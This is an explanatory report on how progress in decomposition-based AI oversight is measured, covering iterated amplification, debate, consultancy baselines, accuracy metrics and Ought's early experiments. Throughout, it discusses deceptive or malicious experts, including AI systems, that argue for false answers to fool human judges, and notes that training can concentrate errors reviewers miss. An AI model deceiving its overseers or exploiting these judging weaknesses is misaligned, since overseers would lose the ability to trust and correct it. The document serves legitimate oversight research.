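# How progress in decomposition-based oversight of AI is measured

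## What is decomposition-based oversight, and why is progress in it hard to see?

Decomposition-based oversight is a way of supervising an AI system on work that nobody can check as a whole. An overseer splits the system's task, or the evaluation of its answer, into parts small enough for a person or a weaker AI system to judge, then combines these judgements into a verdict on the whole. It is part of scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system. The two best-known decomposition-based proposals, iterated amplification and debate, date from 2018.

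A city official has a 400-page engineering report on a flood wall and a half-page summary written by an AI system. According to the summary, the engineers recommend raising the wall because a new one would cost twice as much. The official has no time to read the report and couldn't follow much of it anyway, but she can ask small questions. She asks the AI system where the engineers make the recommendation, reads the paragraph it points to, and finds the recommendation there. She then asks where the costs are and finds a table in which one figure is about double the other. Checking whether the engineers attach any conditions is harder, because a condition could be anywhere in the 400 pages, so she gives each chapter to a different colleague and asks for a one-line answer. The colleague with chapter 9 finds that the wall can take the extra height only if its foundations pass an inspection.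 The summary left that out, and the group found the omission without any one of them reading the whole report.

The *root question*, at the top of a tree of smaller questions, is whether the summary is right. The official is the *judge*, the weaker party who must decide. The AI system is the *expert*, the better-informed party whose answer she must assess.

Decomposition-based oversight works only if many workers who each see a small part of a task can collectively do hard thinking. This hypothesis is called *factored cognition*, which Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes as breaking sophisticated learning and reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. Ought, a non-profit led by Andreas Stuhlmüller, aimed to make AI as useful for open-ended questions as it already was for tasks with clear metrics. Its early experiments used people in every role because the language models of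 2018 and 2019 could not reason about such questions.

In *factored generation*, workers split up the task of producing an answer. Ought gives the example of a participant who must list all the nouns in a sentence. She could hand out pieces of the sentence, collect the short lists and join them. In *factored evaluation*, somebody else has already answered, and the workers split up the task of checking. The participant now has to decide whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer to the same question. The official with the flood report is doing factored evaluation.

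Ought moved from generating answers to evaluating them in March 2019, and its reasons still explain why most work on oversight focuses on evaluation. First, there is little point in assembling an answer from pieces if an expert can already produce a good one. Second, checking an answer is often easier than producing it, as with a Sudoku. Third, a model that cannot copy a demonstration exactly needs evaluation, because the demonstration alone doesn't show which of the model's imperfect attempts is better.

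### From a tree of questions to a training method

A group of colleagues can check one summary, but training an AI system takes thousands or millions of judgements. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed *iterated amplification* as a way to get them. A person, H, receives a question and writes a subquestion, which the current model, X, answers. After a fixed number of these rounds, H composes a final answer from X's replies. A second model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, so that the process can run without a person at every step. X then learns to give directly the answers that this process produces. At first X answers at random and doesn't help H. But H can answer some easy questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then break slightly harder questions into easy ones for X, and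 the cycle repeats at increasing difficulty. The process must always do a little better than X does alone, or X has nothing to learn. Given a hundred-page design document, H would look only at small parts of it. Only training uses the breakdown into subquestions, so the finished model may solve the problem in a quite different way.

*HCH*, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the ideal that this process approaches. In HCH, a person has a question-answering machine that answers exactly as she would if she had the machine herself. In effect, she can consult a copy of herself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end, so nobody could build it. HCH is useful because it precisely defines a vague idea, what a person would conclude after unlimited careful thought. It also separates two worries. The first is that amplification might fail to get near HCH, which would be a machine learning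 problem. The second is that HCH itself might give bad answers to some questions, because no combination of short contributions from one person produces the insight needed. Better training would not fix that.

*Debate* follows only one path through the tree. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AI systems answer the same question and take turns making short statements to convince a human judge; one side's win is the other's loss. The paper uses counting primes as an example. Suppose Alice claims a figure for the number of primes below one million. She must also give a figure for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and Bob, her opponent, names it. Alice then splits that half again. After about twenty rounds they are arguing over a single number, and the judge, who has only done addition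 so far, checks whether it is prime. The judge has then looked at one of the full tree's million leaves. In the flood case, an opposing system would point to the foundations clause in chapter 9, and the official would need to read only that clause.

Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect players and an error-free judge who can do only quick computations, debate can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve in a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. If the judge only checks a single proposed answer, the method reaches NP, a class that appears to be much smaller. They had no proof for human judges. That case rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they called its truth an empirical matter. In amplification, an independent copy of the model answers the subquestions, while in debate an opponent with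 a position to defend answers them.

### Answers nobody can check

The next step should be to test these methods, but that is difficult. Researchers want decomposition-based oversight for answers that nobody can check, yet to count how often the judge was right, they need answers that somebody can check. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists this among the basic difficulties of scalable oversight, because the tasks that call for it are by definition the ones on which people struggle to evaluate performance.

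In the original test of amplification, for example, Christiano and colleagues trained their model on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a network of 64, where a computer can work out the true answer. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the true answers. It also needed only tens of thousands of worked decompositions, against tens of millions of solved examples for ordinary training. But a hand-coded algorithm took the human's place and split every question correctly. The experiments therefore showed that the learning procedure worked on these problems but did not test factored cognition, and Christiano and colleagues said the results shed no light on whether people can decompose interesting real tasks.

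Researchers get around this problem by making the judge artificially weak. They may hide a text from the judge (an *information gap*), use a small language model as judge and a large one as expert, or give only the expert a calculator. In *sandwiching*, non-experts oversee a model and real experts grade the result afterwards. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) point out in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that these non-experts have no straightforward way to be certain of any decision they make. These designs are attractive because everyone would be in that position with a sufficiently capable system. Still, an artificial handicap is only a stand-in for a real lack of expertise. An accurate quotation can make up for a hidden page, but not for years of missing training in a field such as structural engineering.

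A *testbed* is a set of tasks with known answers, plus roles and rules, that researchers can use to compare *protocols*. A protocol fixes who sees what, who may ask what, and how the judgements combine into a verdict. To turn the flood report example into a testbed, researchers would collect a few hundred reports with summaries that engineers had already checked, plant an error in half of the summaries, show the judges one paragraph at a time, and count their correct verdicts.

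### What an accuracy figure leaves open

Suppose the judges in that testbed are right 80% of the time. Whether that is good depends on the *baseline*, the score the same judges reach without the protocol or under a simpler one. If they score 78% by going on how plausible the summary sounds, the decomposition has added very little.

A fair baseline is hard to find. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) object to using a judge who works alone, because that judge has seen less information than a judge under almost any protocol and would lose even to a rather poor one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) introduced a different baseline called *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for one assigned answer, correct in half of the cases, and the judge decides whether to believe it. With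 human experts, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes this experiment and two from 2024, which together cover human and language-model judges. It reports the same ordering, with judges less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant has the wrong answer half the time.

That condition matters a great deal. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, following an earlier criticism, note that the result amounts to saying that a judge does better hearing both sides than hearing only the wrong side half the time. Under consultancy, a judge who believes whatever she hears scores 50%. If the expert could choose which answer to defend, her score would depend on how often it chose correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics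 problems, so she would score above 90% there, though she exercises no oversight in either case.

The human figures can be manipulated in the same way. Dishonest consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time, so those judges were right 60% of the time. If half of the consultants were dishonest, consultancy's overall score of 74% means that judges facing honest ones were right about 88% of the time. If only one consultant in ten had been dishonest, with the same protocol and equally trusting judges, consultancy would have scored roughly 85%, one point more than debate.

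Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose to measure the expert's incentive instead. Their *agent score difference* compares how far the judge believes an expert who argues for the truth with how far she believes one who argues for a falsehood:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after hearing an expert argue for it, and p(false) is the probability that she gives to the false answer after hearing an expert argue for that one. If the two are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. For a judge who believes everything, both are 1 and the difference is zero, which seems the right score. In a small trial with 100 school mathematics problems and GPT-4o mini as judge, debate scored highest, and consultancy scored lower than the judge working alone. If that holds more widely, beating consultancy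 is a low bar. The measure is also limited because researchers have to instruct a model to argue honestly or dishonestly, so they must know the true answer beforehand and trust that a model told to lie resembles one that has learned to lie.

Even with a better measure, it would still be unclear why a score is low. The cause may be the protocol, the task, the judge, the expert, or the way someone split the question. The experiments so far give reason to take all of these seriously.

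The two best judges in the 2023 study were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged between them, so choosing different judges could have moved the average by several points. Judges' existing beliefs also matter. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people assessed claims about COVID-19. Debate beat consultancy for both sceptics and those who accepted the scientific consensus, but the benefits were greater for those who accepted the consensus.

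Changing the experts can make a protocol's advantage disappear. When AI systems replaced people in the 2023 study, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, which was not a detectable difference. They also rated the AI debaters as much worse at answering an opponent's arguments. These results reflected the models of the time. Stronger models bring a different problem. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more readily with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

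The choice of task can hide an effect. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found no significant gain from extra debate turns, although in theory longer debates should settle harder questions. They suspect that their school mathematics problems were too simple to need the extra turns. If so, the null result is very little evidence about debate in general.

In an early experiment, Ought had strangers work on mathematical programming puzzles in ten-minute shifts. Some participants could not have solved the puzzles even with unlimited time, so it was hard to tell whether a failure was due to the decomposition.

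One partial remedy is to set a *milestone*, a result stated in advance whose achievement would count as progress. For the flood testbed, the milestone might be that judges who see one paragraph at a time reject the faulty summary in 95 cases out of 100. They would do this against an expert who earns a bonus for every error they miss, on reports that none of them has worked with before. Setting a milestone like this commits the researchers to a task, a kind of judge and a kind of expert before anyone has seen a score. It also lets sceptics object to the milestone while the experiment can still be changed.

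## What results would show that it is working?

The milestone for the flood testbed bundles several claims together. Judges who see one paragraph at a time have to judge that paragraph well, and their small verdicts have to add up to a correct large one. An expert with money at stake has to fail to fool them, on reports that are new to them. If the judges miss the target of 95 in 100, nobody can tell which of these claims was wrong. It is easier to learn something by testing the claims separately, as a ladder of milestones:

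1. The parts are easier to judge than the whole.
2. Accuracy rises as judges ask more subquestions or as the tree gets deeper.
3. The verdict holds when an expert tries to deceive the judge.
4. The method works in new domains without retuning.
5. A model trained on the verdicts behaves better.

The order of these claims is this report's own and doesn't come from Ought or any other research group. It starts with what a few judges can test cheaply and ends with a claim that takes a training run to test. Each claim also comes before the ones that would be hard to interpret without it. For instance, if judges can't assess a single paragraph, a tree of paragraphs that produces the right verdict probably did so by luck or through a clue the researchers overlooked.

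### Measuring the improvement

The simplest measure is the gain over the unaided judge, which is the judges' accuracy under the protocol minus their accuracy alone. Suppose the judges are right about 55% of the flood summaries alone and 75% with the protocol, while engineers who read the full reports are right about 95%. The gain is 20 points. Whether that is a lot depends on how much there was to gain, so it helps to divide by the distance between the unaided judge and the expert:

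share of the gap recovered = (protocol − unaided) / (expert − unaided)

Here the score is 20/40, or one half. A score of 0 means that the protocol didn't help, and a score of 1 means that the judge did as well as the expert. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on experiments with human debaters, sets a goal of 1, meaning that a judge who has not read a story answers questions about it as well as an expert. The measure becomes unstable when the gap is small. If the engineers score 95% and the unaided judges 91%, a single percentage point is a quarter of the gap.

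Both measures use the unaided judge as a baseline, which is a weakness because she lacks information. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) therefore adds a second baseline, double consultancy. Two experts each write five turns of argument without seeing the other's, and the judge reads both in random order. Since she has read both experts' arguments, any further gain under debate should come from the experts answering each other.

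A harder baseline is *open consultancy*, in which the expert chooses which answer to defend. In two studies with human judges, *Confirmation bias* found no overall advantage over open consultancy for judges who received extra help. It also reported that, as of 2025, there was no known published test in which any protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model as the expert. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to make people more accurate today, but it is weaker evidence about oversight, because judges can score well under open consultancy just by trusting the expert.

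A fair comparison should also account for time spent. Ought (2018) found that reading-comprehension questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when participants split them up. A researcher could give a single judge two hours with the undivided question. If she does as well as the group, splitting that question added time without improving the answer. This comparison is awkward when the judge's handicap is a hidden text, because reading the text removes the handicap. It works better when she lacks expertise, because she can't gain that in two hours.

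### Why false acceptance matters most

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but wrongly accepting a claim is usually worse than wrongly rejecting one. In its 2020 experiment on arguments about film reviews, Ought therefore used two standard measures from classification:

precision = true claims accepted / all claims accepted

recall = true claims accepted / all true claims

If the judges accept 40 of 100 correct flood summaries and 4 of 100 faulty ones, precision is 40/44, or 91%, but recall is only 40% and accuracy is 68%. Ought cared most about high precision and tried to raise recall only once precision was high enough.

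This makes sense for oversight. If the judges reject a good summary, the city loses some time, but if they accept the summary that omits the foundations clause, the city may build on foundations that can't take the weight. Training on the verdicts would also reward the model for the omission and teach it to leave out similar clauses. Ought gave a related warning in its 2018 talk about automating the steps of a decomposition. It said that when an algorithm makes many choices in sequence, even a fairly low rate of false positives can cascade into a series of inappropriate actions.

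Precision alone can mislead because it depends on the share of claims that are true. Suppose the same judges receive 100 correct summaries and 1,000 faulty ones. If their acceptance rates stay the same, they accept 40 of each, and precision falls to 50%. The rate of false acceptance is more stable, at 4% in both cases. A protocol can also reach perfect precision by accepting almost nothing, so recall has to be reported too.

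Researchers should report accuracy separately for cases in which the expert defends the wrong answer. That figure doesn't depend on how often the expert lies, which nobody will know once the system is in use.

### Why easier parts are not enough

Researchers can test whether the parts are easier to judge than the whole by giving similar judges one or the other and comparing their accuracy. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that current protocols assume a person can judge each part clearly and correctly. On many research tasks, some parts will still need judgement calls on which experts will disagree. They argue that decomposition is still useful as long as people can judge each part correctly more easily than the main task, but they call this an open question for research on whether advanced AI systems are safe.

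The flood summary has the same difficulty. A reader can easily confirm that chapter 9 contains a condition about the foundations, but two engineers might disagree about whether it is important enough to include in half a page.

If judges do better on the parts than on the whole, researchers can rule out that splitting merely moves the difficulty elsewhere, but they can't yet conclude that the overall verdict will improve. Suppose judges assess 70% of whole summaries correctly and 90% of individual parts. If a correct verdict needs four correct judgements, and the errors are independent, the chance of a correct verdict is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which is slightly worse than the 70% they achieve on whole summaries.

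The longer a valid argument is, the more likely it is to be rejected because of a judge's error. Ought's 2020 experiment used a weakest-link rule, under which a claim counts as true only if the judges accept every step in its support. If each judgement has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a valid argument with 4 steps passes with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81%. With 50 steps, the probability falls to 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

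The rule still rejects most faulty arguments. An argument with one bad step is accepted only if a judge misses that step and all the other steps pass, which happens about 4% of the time with 4 steps and 0.4% with 50. With equal numbers of valid and faulty arguments, precision is 95% at either length. A researcher who reported only precision would not notice that the rule rejects almost all 50-step arguments, whether valid or faulty.

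The obvious remedy is *ensembling*. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a plan to give the same subtask to several people and let them vote, so that a malicious expert could never win just because somebody made an avoidable mistake. With five independent judges per step, the majority errs only if at least three judges err, which happens about 0.12% of the time. A valid 50-step argument then passes about 94% of the time, but checking it takes 250 judgements instead of 50.

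But this calculation holds only if the judges make different mistakes. If all five misread the same steps for the same reason, the majority is wrong 5% of the time, as a single judge is, and the long argument again passes 8% of the time. Even if only a fifth of each judge's errors are shared by all five, the argument passes about 59% of the time.

Bowkis and colleagues expect such overlap because human reviewers share biases, and copies of an AI system share weights and training data. They imagine ten research papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not secretly pursuing its own goals. If all ten rest on the same mistaken assumption, anyone who treats them as independent will be far too confident. They think existing oversight protocols don't handle this problem satisfactorily.

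Voting can even make things worse. If an expert words a false step so persuasively that each judge has a 60% chance of accepting it, a majority of five independent judges will accept it 68% of the time. The average error rate of 5% is then of little use, because a deceptive expert will look for the steps on which judges do worst.

### Does a larger tree help?

To show that accuracy rises with depth, an experiment has to test the same claims with trees of several depths and have every judge read the same amount of text. In Ought's 2020 experiment, some judges of the deeper trees could read more than the judges of the shallower ones, and Ought recommended controlling this more carefully in future.

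A clear rise in accuracy as trees get larger would show that not all of the benefit comes from the first few quotations. This matters because harder work needs larger trees, and nobody will be able to check directly whether the largest ones give correct answers. Researchers would have to extrapolate from the sizes they can check. But the rise might level off just beyond those sizes, and it might depend on experts who are trying to help. If accuracy doesn't rise, the questions may have been too easy to need a larger tree.

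### Deception, new domains and training

Ought wrote in 2019 that it had to show that the judge consistently chooses the honest answer, even when the malicious expert is very strong or has many advantages. Researchers therefore need to measure accuracy on the wrong-answer cases as the experts improve, rather than rely on a single trial against an ordinary liar.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues offer a way to study that trend. Alongside the agent score difference, they define an *expected agent score* as a measure of how persuasive the expert is:

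EAS = q × log p(true) + (1 − q) × log p(false)

Here q is how often the expert argues for the true answer, and the two probabilities are the same as in the agent score difference. If the agent score difference rises with the expected agent score, more persuasive experts gain more from honesty. In the trial, the difference rose with the expected score under debate but showed no significant trend under consultancy. The trial used only five expert set-ups, built from three 2024 models, so it is weak evidence for a forecast about much stronger systems.

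If the protocol succeeds when the expert is trying to deceive, that would show that it doesn't depend on the expert being well-meaning. A better liar might still defeat it, since experimenters can test only the deception that they or their models can produce.

A protocol may also work only on the material its designers practised on. In 2019 Ought's participants judged answers about music reviews, and many of their strategies fit only those reviews and the rules of the game. Numerical settings can likewise fit only the data used to choose them. Ought acknowledged that it chose the voting rule and acceptance threshold for its 2020 analysis after seeing the data.

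A proper test would fix the instructions, voting rule and threshold on one kind of text, then apply them unchanged to others. For harder tasks with known answers, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using work that is easy for a specialist to check but hard for a non-specialist, or finished research whose results appeared after the model's training cutoff. Success on several such tasks would rule out overfitting to a single testbed, but it would not test the method on questions that nobody can answer.

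For the last milestone, researchers could train one copy of the model on the protocol's verdicts and another on ordinary ratings from the same judges, who would spend the same number of hours on each. Specialists who took no part in the training would then grade both copies. This is a tougher test than judging a fixed set of answers, because training pushes the model toward whatever the judges accept. As Bowkis and colleagues argue, this concentrates the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Judges who reject 96% of a model's faulty answers before training may reject a far smaller share afterwards.

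An improvement would show that the signal was good enough to train that model at that strength of training. A more capable model might still find a weakness in the signal that this one missed. The improvement also wouldn't necessarily support factored cognition. If larger trees had made no difference, the benefit may have come from something simpler, such as making judges slow down and look for quotations.

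### What Ought and its funder asked for

Ought's own aims were more ambitious and less exact than most of these tests. In a 2018 talk, it asked whether many short contributions can match one person working over time on "essentially all important tasks", and whether they can do better than other systematic ways of solving problems if the tree is large enough. Ought planned to study both questions with problems that seemed especially hard to split. One was a puzzle of the kind that people solve in the shower the next morning, but each participant could spend at most 15 minutes on it. Others were exercises from the middle of a textbook, which readers normally attempt after solving many easier ones, and fact-checks of politicians' statements, where people often rely on judgements they find hard to put into words.

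By 2020, Ought's goals for evaluation included accuracy that improved with depth, the number of layers of support beneath the root claim. A tree of depth 5 would then reliably settle more claims than a tree of depth 2. Ought also wanted the method to work on entire collections of books instead of single-page reviews, and eventually to let judges with no knowledge of a field spot-check complex arguments from its experts.

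These aims correspond fairly well to the milestones on depth and new domains, though the spot-checking would require more than either. None of the aims included a numerical threshold. "Reliably" could mean 80% or 99%, which makes a very large difference in a 50-step argument. The aims also don't specify how strong the opposing expert should be. An outsider using this list would have trouble identifying a disappointing result, though they could recognise a spectacular success.

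Ought's funder, Open Philanthropy, was vaguer still. Its public grant page, *Ought — General Support (2018)*, lists six questions for the annual follow-up. They cover progress in hiring, research, implementation and testing, whether other researchers had noticed the work or built on it, and whether any significant plans had changed. None mentions accuracy or any other experimental result. The grant investigator leaned strongly towards renewing or increasing the support if Ought made research progress that "looks impressive to us and our technical advisors", and considered other measures of success less important at that stage.

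Relying on expert advisers' judgment is a sensible way to fund a new organisation that doesn't yet know which experiments to run, but a poor way to show others whether the idea works, because experts can be impressed by clever research that leaves the main question open. Not all of the advisers were independent of the project, either. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original papers on amplification and debate, advised Open Philanthropy while also funding Ought and sitting on its board. Open Philanthropy made further grants in 2019 and 2020, but these are no substitute for a published result.

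### What would count against the hypothesis

A successful trial is more informative than a failed one because it shows that at least one way of splitting the task works with real judges. A failure may mean that the task can't be split, or that the participants had a poor strategy, too little time or too small a tree. Ought solved only a few of the reading problems it attempted in one-hour sessions in 2018, but thought that its participants could have solved many or all of them with more time. It described these experiments as exploratory and did not intend them as substantial evidence either way.

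A commenter on *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition* thought Ought's general strategy was to try things that would help build a case for safety if they worked, rather than things whose failure would show that factored cognition can't work. The commenter didn't expect a small group of people to solve hard textbook exercises without additional tricks, such as automating some of the splitting, and doubted that Ought expected it either.

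A success can be much stronger evidence than a failure, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a researcher gives the hypothesis a 50% chance of being true. She thinks a small trial would succeed 20% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 2% of the time if it is false, perhaps because of a leaked clue. A success should raise her confidence to 91%, but a failure should lower it only to 45%, because she expected the trial to fail anyway. Ten independent failures would lower it to 12%, but ten failures with the same bad strategy would tell her little more than one.

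This reasoning is risky because a researcher can always blame the last strategy and try another. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) reported the film-review results. The researcher Wei Dai commented that they did not seem very conclusive and asked whether this was the final update, because he could find nothing more recent. If a series of experiments stops at an ambiguous result, outsiders can't tell whether the researchers lost faith in the idea or just moved on.

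Researchers can make a failure more informative by designing trials that would probably succeed if the hypothesis were true. If the researcher in the example could raise that chance of success from 20% to 80%, one failure would cut her confidence in the hypothesis from 50% to 17%. She could first check that her participants can solve the undivided problem when they have enough time. She could then let people who understand the problem decide how to divide it, and keep enlarging the tree until accuracy stops rising.

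The researcher could also use *oracles*, which Ought introduced in 2018 to save time. An oracle is a participant with full background information and no time limit who answers subquestions directly. Ought used oracles for the subquestions that seemed least informative about whether decomposition works. The researcher could instead have them answer every subquestion that the judge at the root asks, and make sure the answers are correct. If the judge still reaches the wrong verdict, a deeper tree under the same subquestions wouldn't have helped, because at best it would have given the judge the same correct answers.

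One judge's failure might only mean that she asked the wrong subquestions, so the trial needs many judges and several carefully designed splits. If people who can solve a class of problems whole keep failing however the problems are split, that would be strong evidence against factored cognition for that class. If the class is important enough, the answer to Ought's question of whether decomposition works for essentially all important tasks would also be no, though decomposition might still be useful elsewhere. For factored evaluation, the result to worry about is a steady fall in accuracy as the honest and the deceptive expert both become more skilled, because the method would be getting less reliable as the systems it has to supervise got stronger.

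## What did the first experiments with people find?

By July 2018, Ought had run only informal tests in which one person worked through a whole tree of subquestions. That autumn it began two series of experiments with groups. In one, participants split questions into a tree of subquestions. In the other, they worked on the same problem one after another. Both were factored generation, since the participants had to produce the answers themselves.

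Ought ran the tree experiments in seven one-hour online sessions, each with 7 to 10 people. Participants came from the AI developer OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI) and similar organisations. Stuhlmüller confirmed on a forum that Ought's early participants knew the research behind the experiments, so they were not typical of the public. In six of the sessions, participants answered reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Each person saw one small piece of the tree at a time and usually had 90 seconds to contribute.

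Ought hesitated to draw conclusions from the few questions the groups solved, but said that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It suspected that SAT questions didn't test the hardest part of the problem. The 90-second limit forced people to split up the work, but it also made them frantic, which may have made the questions harder than they needed to be. Ought decided that its later experiments should instead limit how much each person could read and write.

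### The relay

*Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes the other series, which ran from September to November 2018. The players were 103 volunteer programmers, and the problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require a short computer program. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of smaller positive whole numbers. The first player had ten minutes to make notes in a shared document and write code in a shared editor. A new player, who had not seen this work before, then took over for ten minutes, and so on until a player's answer passed the website's automatic check.

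The players started 40 problems and solved 4. They spent only 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, without having to read anyone else's notes. Many of the relays therefore stopped too early to test the method fairly, and only 25 passed through more than five people.

In the longest relay, 41 players spent almost seven hours on one problem and failed to solve it. Their code contained a single wrong line, which nobody managed to find in the ten minutes each had. In another relay, the answer was off by about one hundred-millionth, so the problem counted as unsolved.

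One player commented on the write-up that some problems came with ten pages of notes and no clear next step, and that in a few cases just reading the notes took the full ten minutes. The player's best turns came when an earlier player had left a self-contained job. For a problem about prime numbers, for example, someone had worked out that the solution needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and the player could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. Factored cognition needs subtasks like this, and the other cases were difficult because nobody had produced one.

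Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than the usual way of solving such problems. They hadn't made a rigorous comparison, and they thought players might improve as they learned to coordinate. One of the organisers later wrote that the results showed little about factored cognition in general, because the problems, the teams or the software could have been at fault. The relay was also a loose test of the idea, because every player could read the original problem and all the notes, whereas a worker in a decomposition tree sees only one part.

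### Why Ought switched to checking answers

In March 2019, Ought switched from asking participants to produce answers to asking them to evaluate answers, partly because checking an answer is often easier than producing one.

Another reason came from the experiments themselves. Ought found that any interesting task needed an extremely large tree of subquestions. Oracles could answer most of the subquestions directly, leaving participants to work only on the most difficult branches, but somebody would have to choose those branches. An adversary who wins by finding a case where decomposition fails would have a strong reason to choose well. With an adversary, though, the experiment has one side defending an answer and another attacking it, which is already close to factored evaluation.

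### The album-review game

Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, a modified version of a 2019 talk, gives the example of somebody who doesn't feel like the best person to decide whether they should have laser eye surgery. Ought's first factored-evaluation experiments put a judge in a similar position by hiding from her an album review from the music website Pitchfork. The root question was what the reviewer thought of the album.

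The judge could read at most 650 characters, so she could never see the whole review. Two experts who could read all of it each gave her an answer. One was honest, and the other was malicious and tried to make her accept a plausible wrong answer. She could ask up to six questions before choosing. The experts could lie about anything except the wording of a quotation and its position in the review.

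Suppose the honest expert answers that the reviewer admires the singer but finds the album tedious, and the malicious expert answers that the reviewer loves it. The judge asks what the reviewer's harshest remark is. The honest expert quotes a complaint about the last four songs. The malicious expert claims that the complaint is about the singer's previous album and offers a milder remark instead. A second judge must decide which answer is honest. He may ask where the complaint appears and what comes just before it, and each of his questions goes to another judge. A branch ends when a judge is willing to choose an answer without asking more questions. The choices then pass back up the tree until the first judge can make hers.

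Ought reported later in 2019 that it had not yet shown that factored evaluation works reliably in this game. Its account gives no figure for how often judges chose the honest answer, and one tree was still unfinished after more than two months. Readers cannot tell from this account whether judges were right, say, 80% of the time or did no better than guessing.

Ought had hoped that good strategies would emerge as participants played, received feedback and tried to win. Some interesting tactics did emerge, but Ought concluded that a few people would have to work on strategy in a concentrated way, preferably with a background in probability and logic. It listed four strategies that people had tried:

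- Split each expert's answer into separate claims, and have the experts provide evidence for each claim and argue about whose evidence is better.
- Ask the experts how likely each answer is to be the better one and which parts of it are likely to mislead.
- Ask the experts what procedure the judge should use to choose between the answers, then follow it.
- Have the experts write out a complete argument for each answer in a standard format, then check the two arguments.

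None of them seemed sufficient to Ought. The second and third are weak because a malicious expert can lie about the probabilities or recommend a procedure that favours the wrong answer. The fourth at least prevents the expert from changing the argument after seeing which part a judge doubts. Ought's next experiment used much the same approach.

### How the claim trees worked

In the experiment Ought published in January 2020, its staff built the arguments in advance, so participants only had to judge them. An expert read a randomly chosen Roger Ebert film review and wrote a root claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false, and this opinion served as the correct answer.

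The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false. Each claim came in three versions. At depth 0, the claim had no supporting argument. At depth 1, the expert supported the claim directly with quotations from the review. At depth 2, the expert supported it with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. One subclaim about the film above might be that the reviewer praises how its heroine stands up to her boss. A second expert, who had also read the review, rebutted each step using only quotations. A rebuttal might show that the first expert had taken a sentence out of context.

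Each judge saw only one step, whereas a judge in a debate usually sees the entire exchange before choosing a winner. Some judges saw the root claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was, from 0% to 100%, if all the subclaims were true. Others saw a subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely the subclaim was. Under the weakest-link rule, the group accepted the root claim only if every step passed.

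At least four people judged each step, and Ought combined their answers using two settings. The *percentile* set where the combined figure fell within the range of answers. If four judges say 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, towards the sceptical end, and the 50th is 25%, in the middle. The step passed if this figure exceeded the *threshold*.

Ought built trees for 51 reviews and analysed the 49 that had enough judgements, 24 with true root claims and 25 with false ones. It collected 2,722 judgements, 1,552 of them on depth-2 trees, which had 4.2 steps on average.

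### How accurate the judges were

Judges who saw only the claim could not tell whether it was true. Their median answer was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose between true and false, they were right on 20 of 51. So anything the judges achieved at greater depths came from the arguments, not from the plausibility of the claims.

Ought then looked for the settings that would accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 80%. It did this separately for each depth:

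| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51, so they seem to include the two trees that Ought otherwise left out.

A rule that rejected every claim would be right 51% of the time, so the gain at depth 2 is about 18 points. The precision of 0.91 comes from only 11 accepted claims, so the ordinary 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 59% to almost 100%. The difference between depths 1 and 2 is one more true claim and one fewer false one, and Ought said that its results didn't show whether the two depths really differ.

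Depth 2 also had some advantages. Ought told its experts to write claims that a depth-2 tree would support best. Judges of a root claim could read up to 400 characters of subclaims, compared with 200 characters of supporting quotations at depth 1. If depth helped much, the benefit should have shown up here.

A bigger problem is that Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. At depth 2, it settled on the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%. A typical depth-2 tree received about 32 judgements, and a single one well below 23% was usually enough to reject the claim. This rule did well because the judges were generally too trusting. Even when the claim or subclaim they judged was false, their average answer was usually above 50%, so the low answers provided most of the information.

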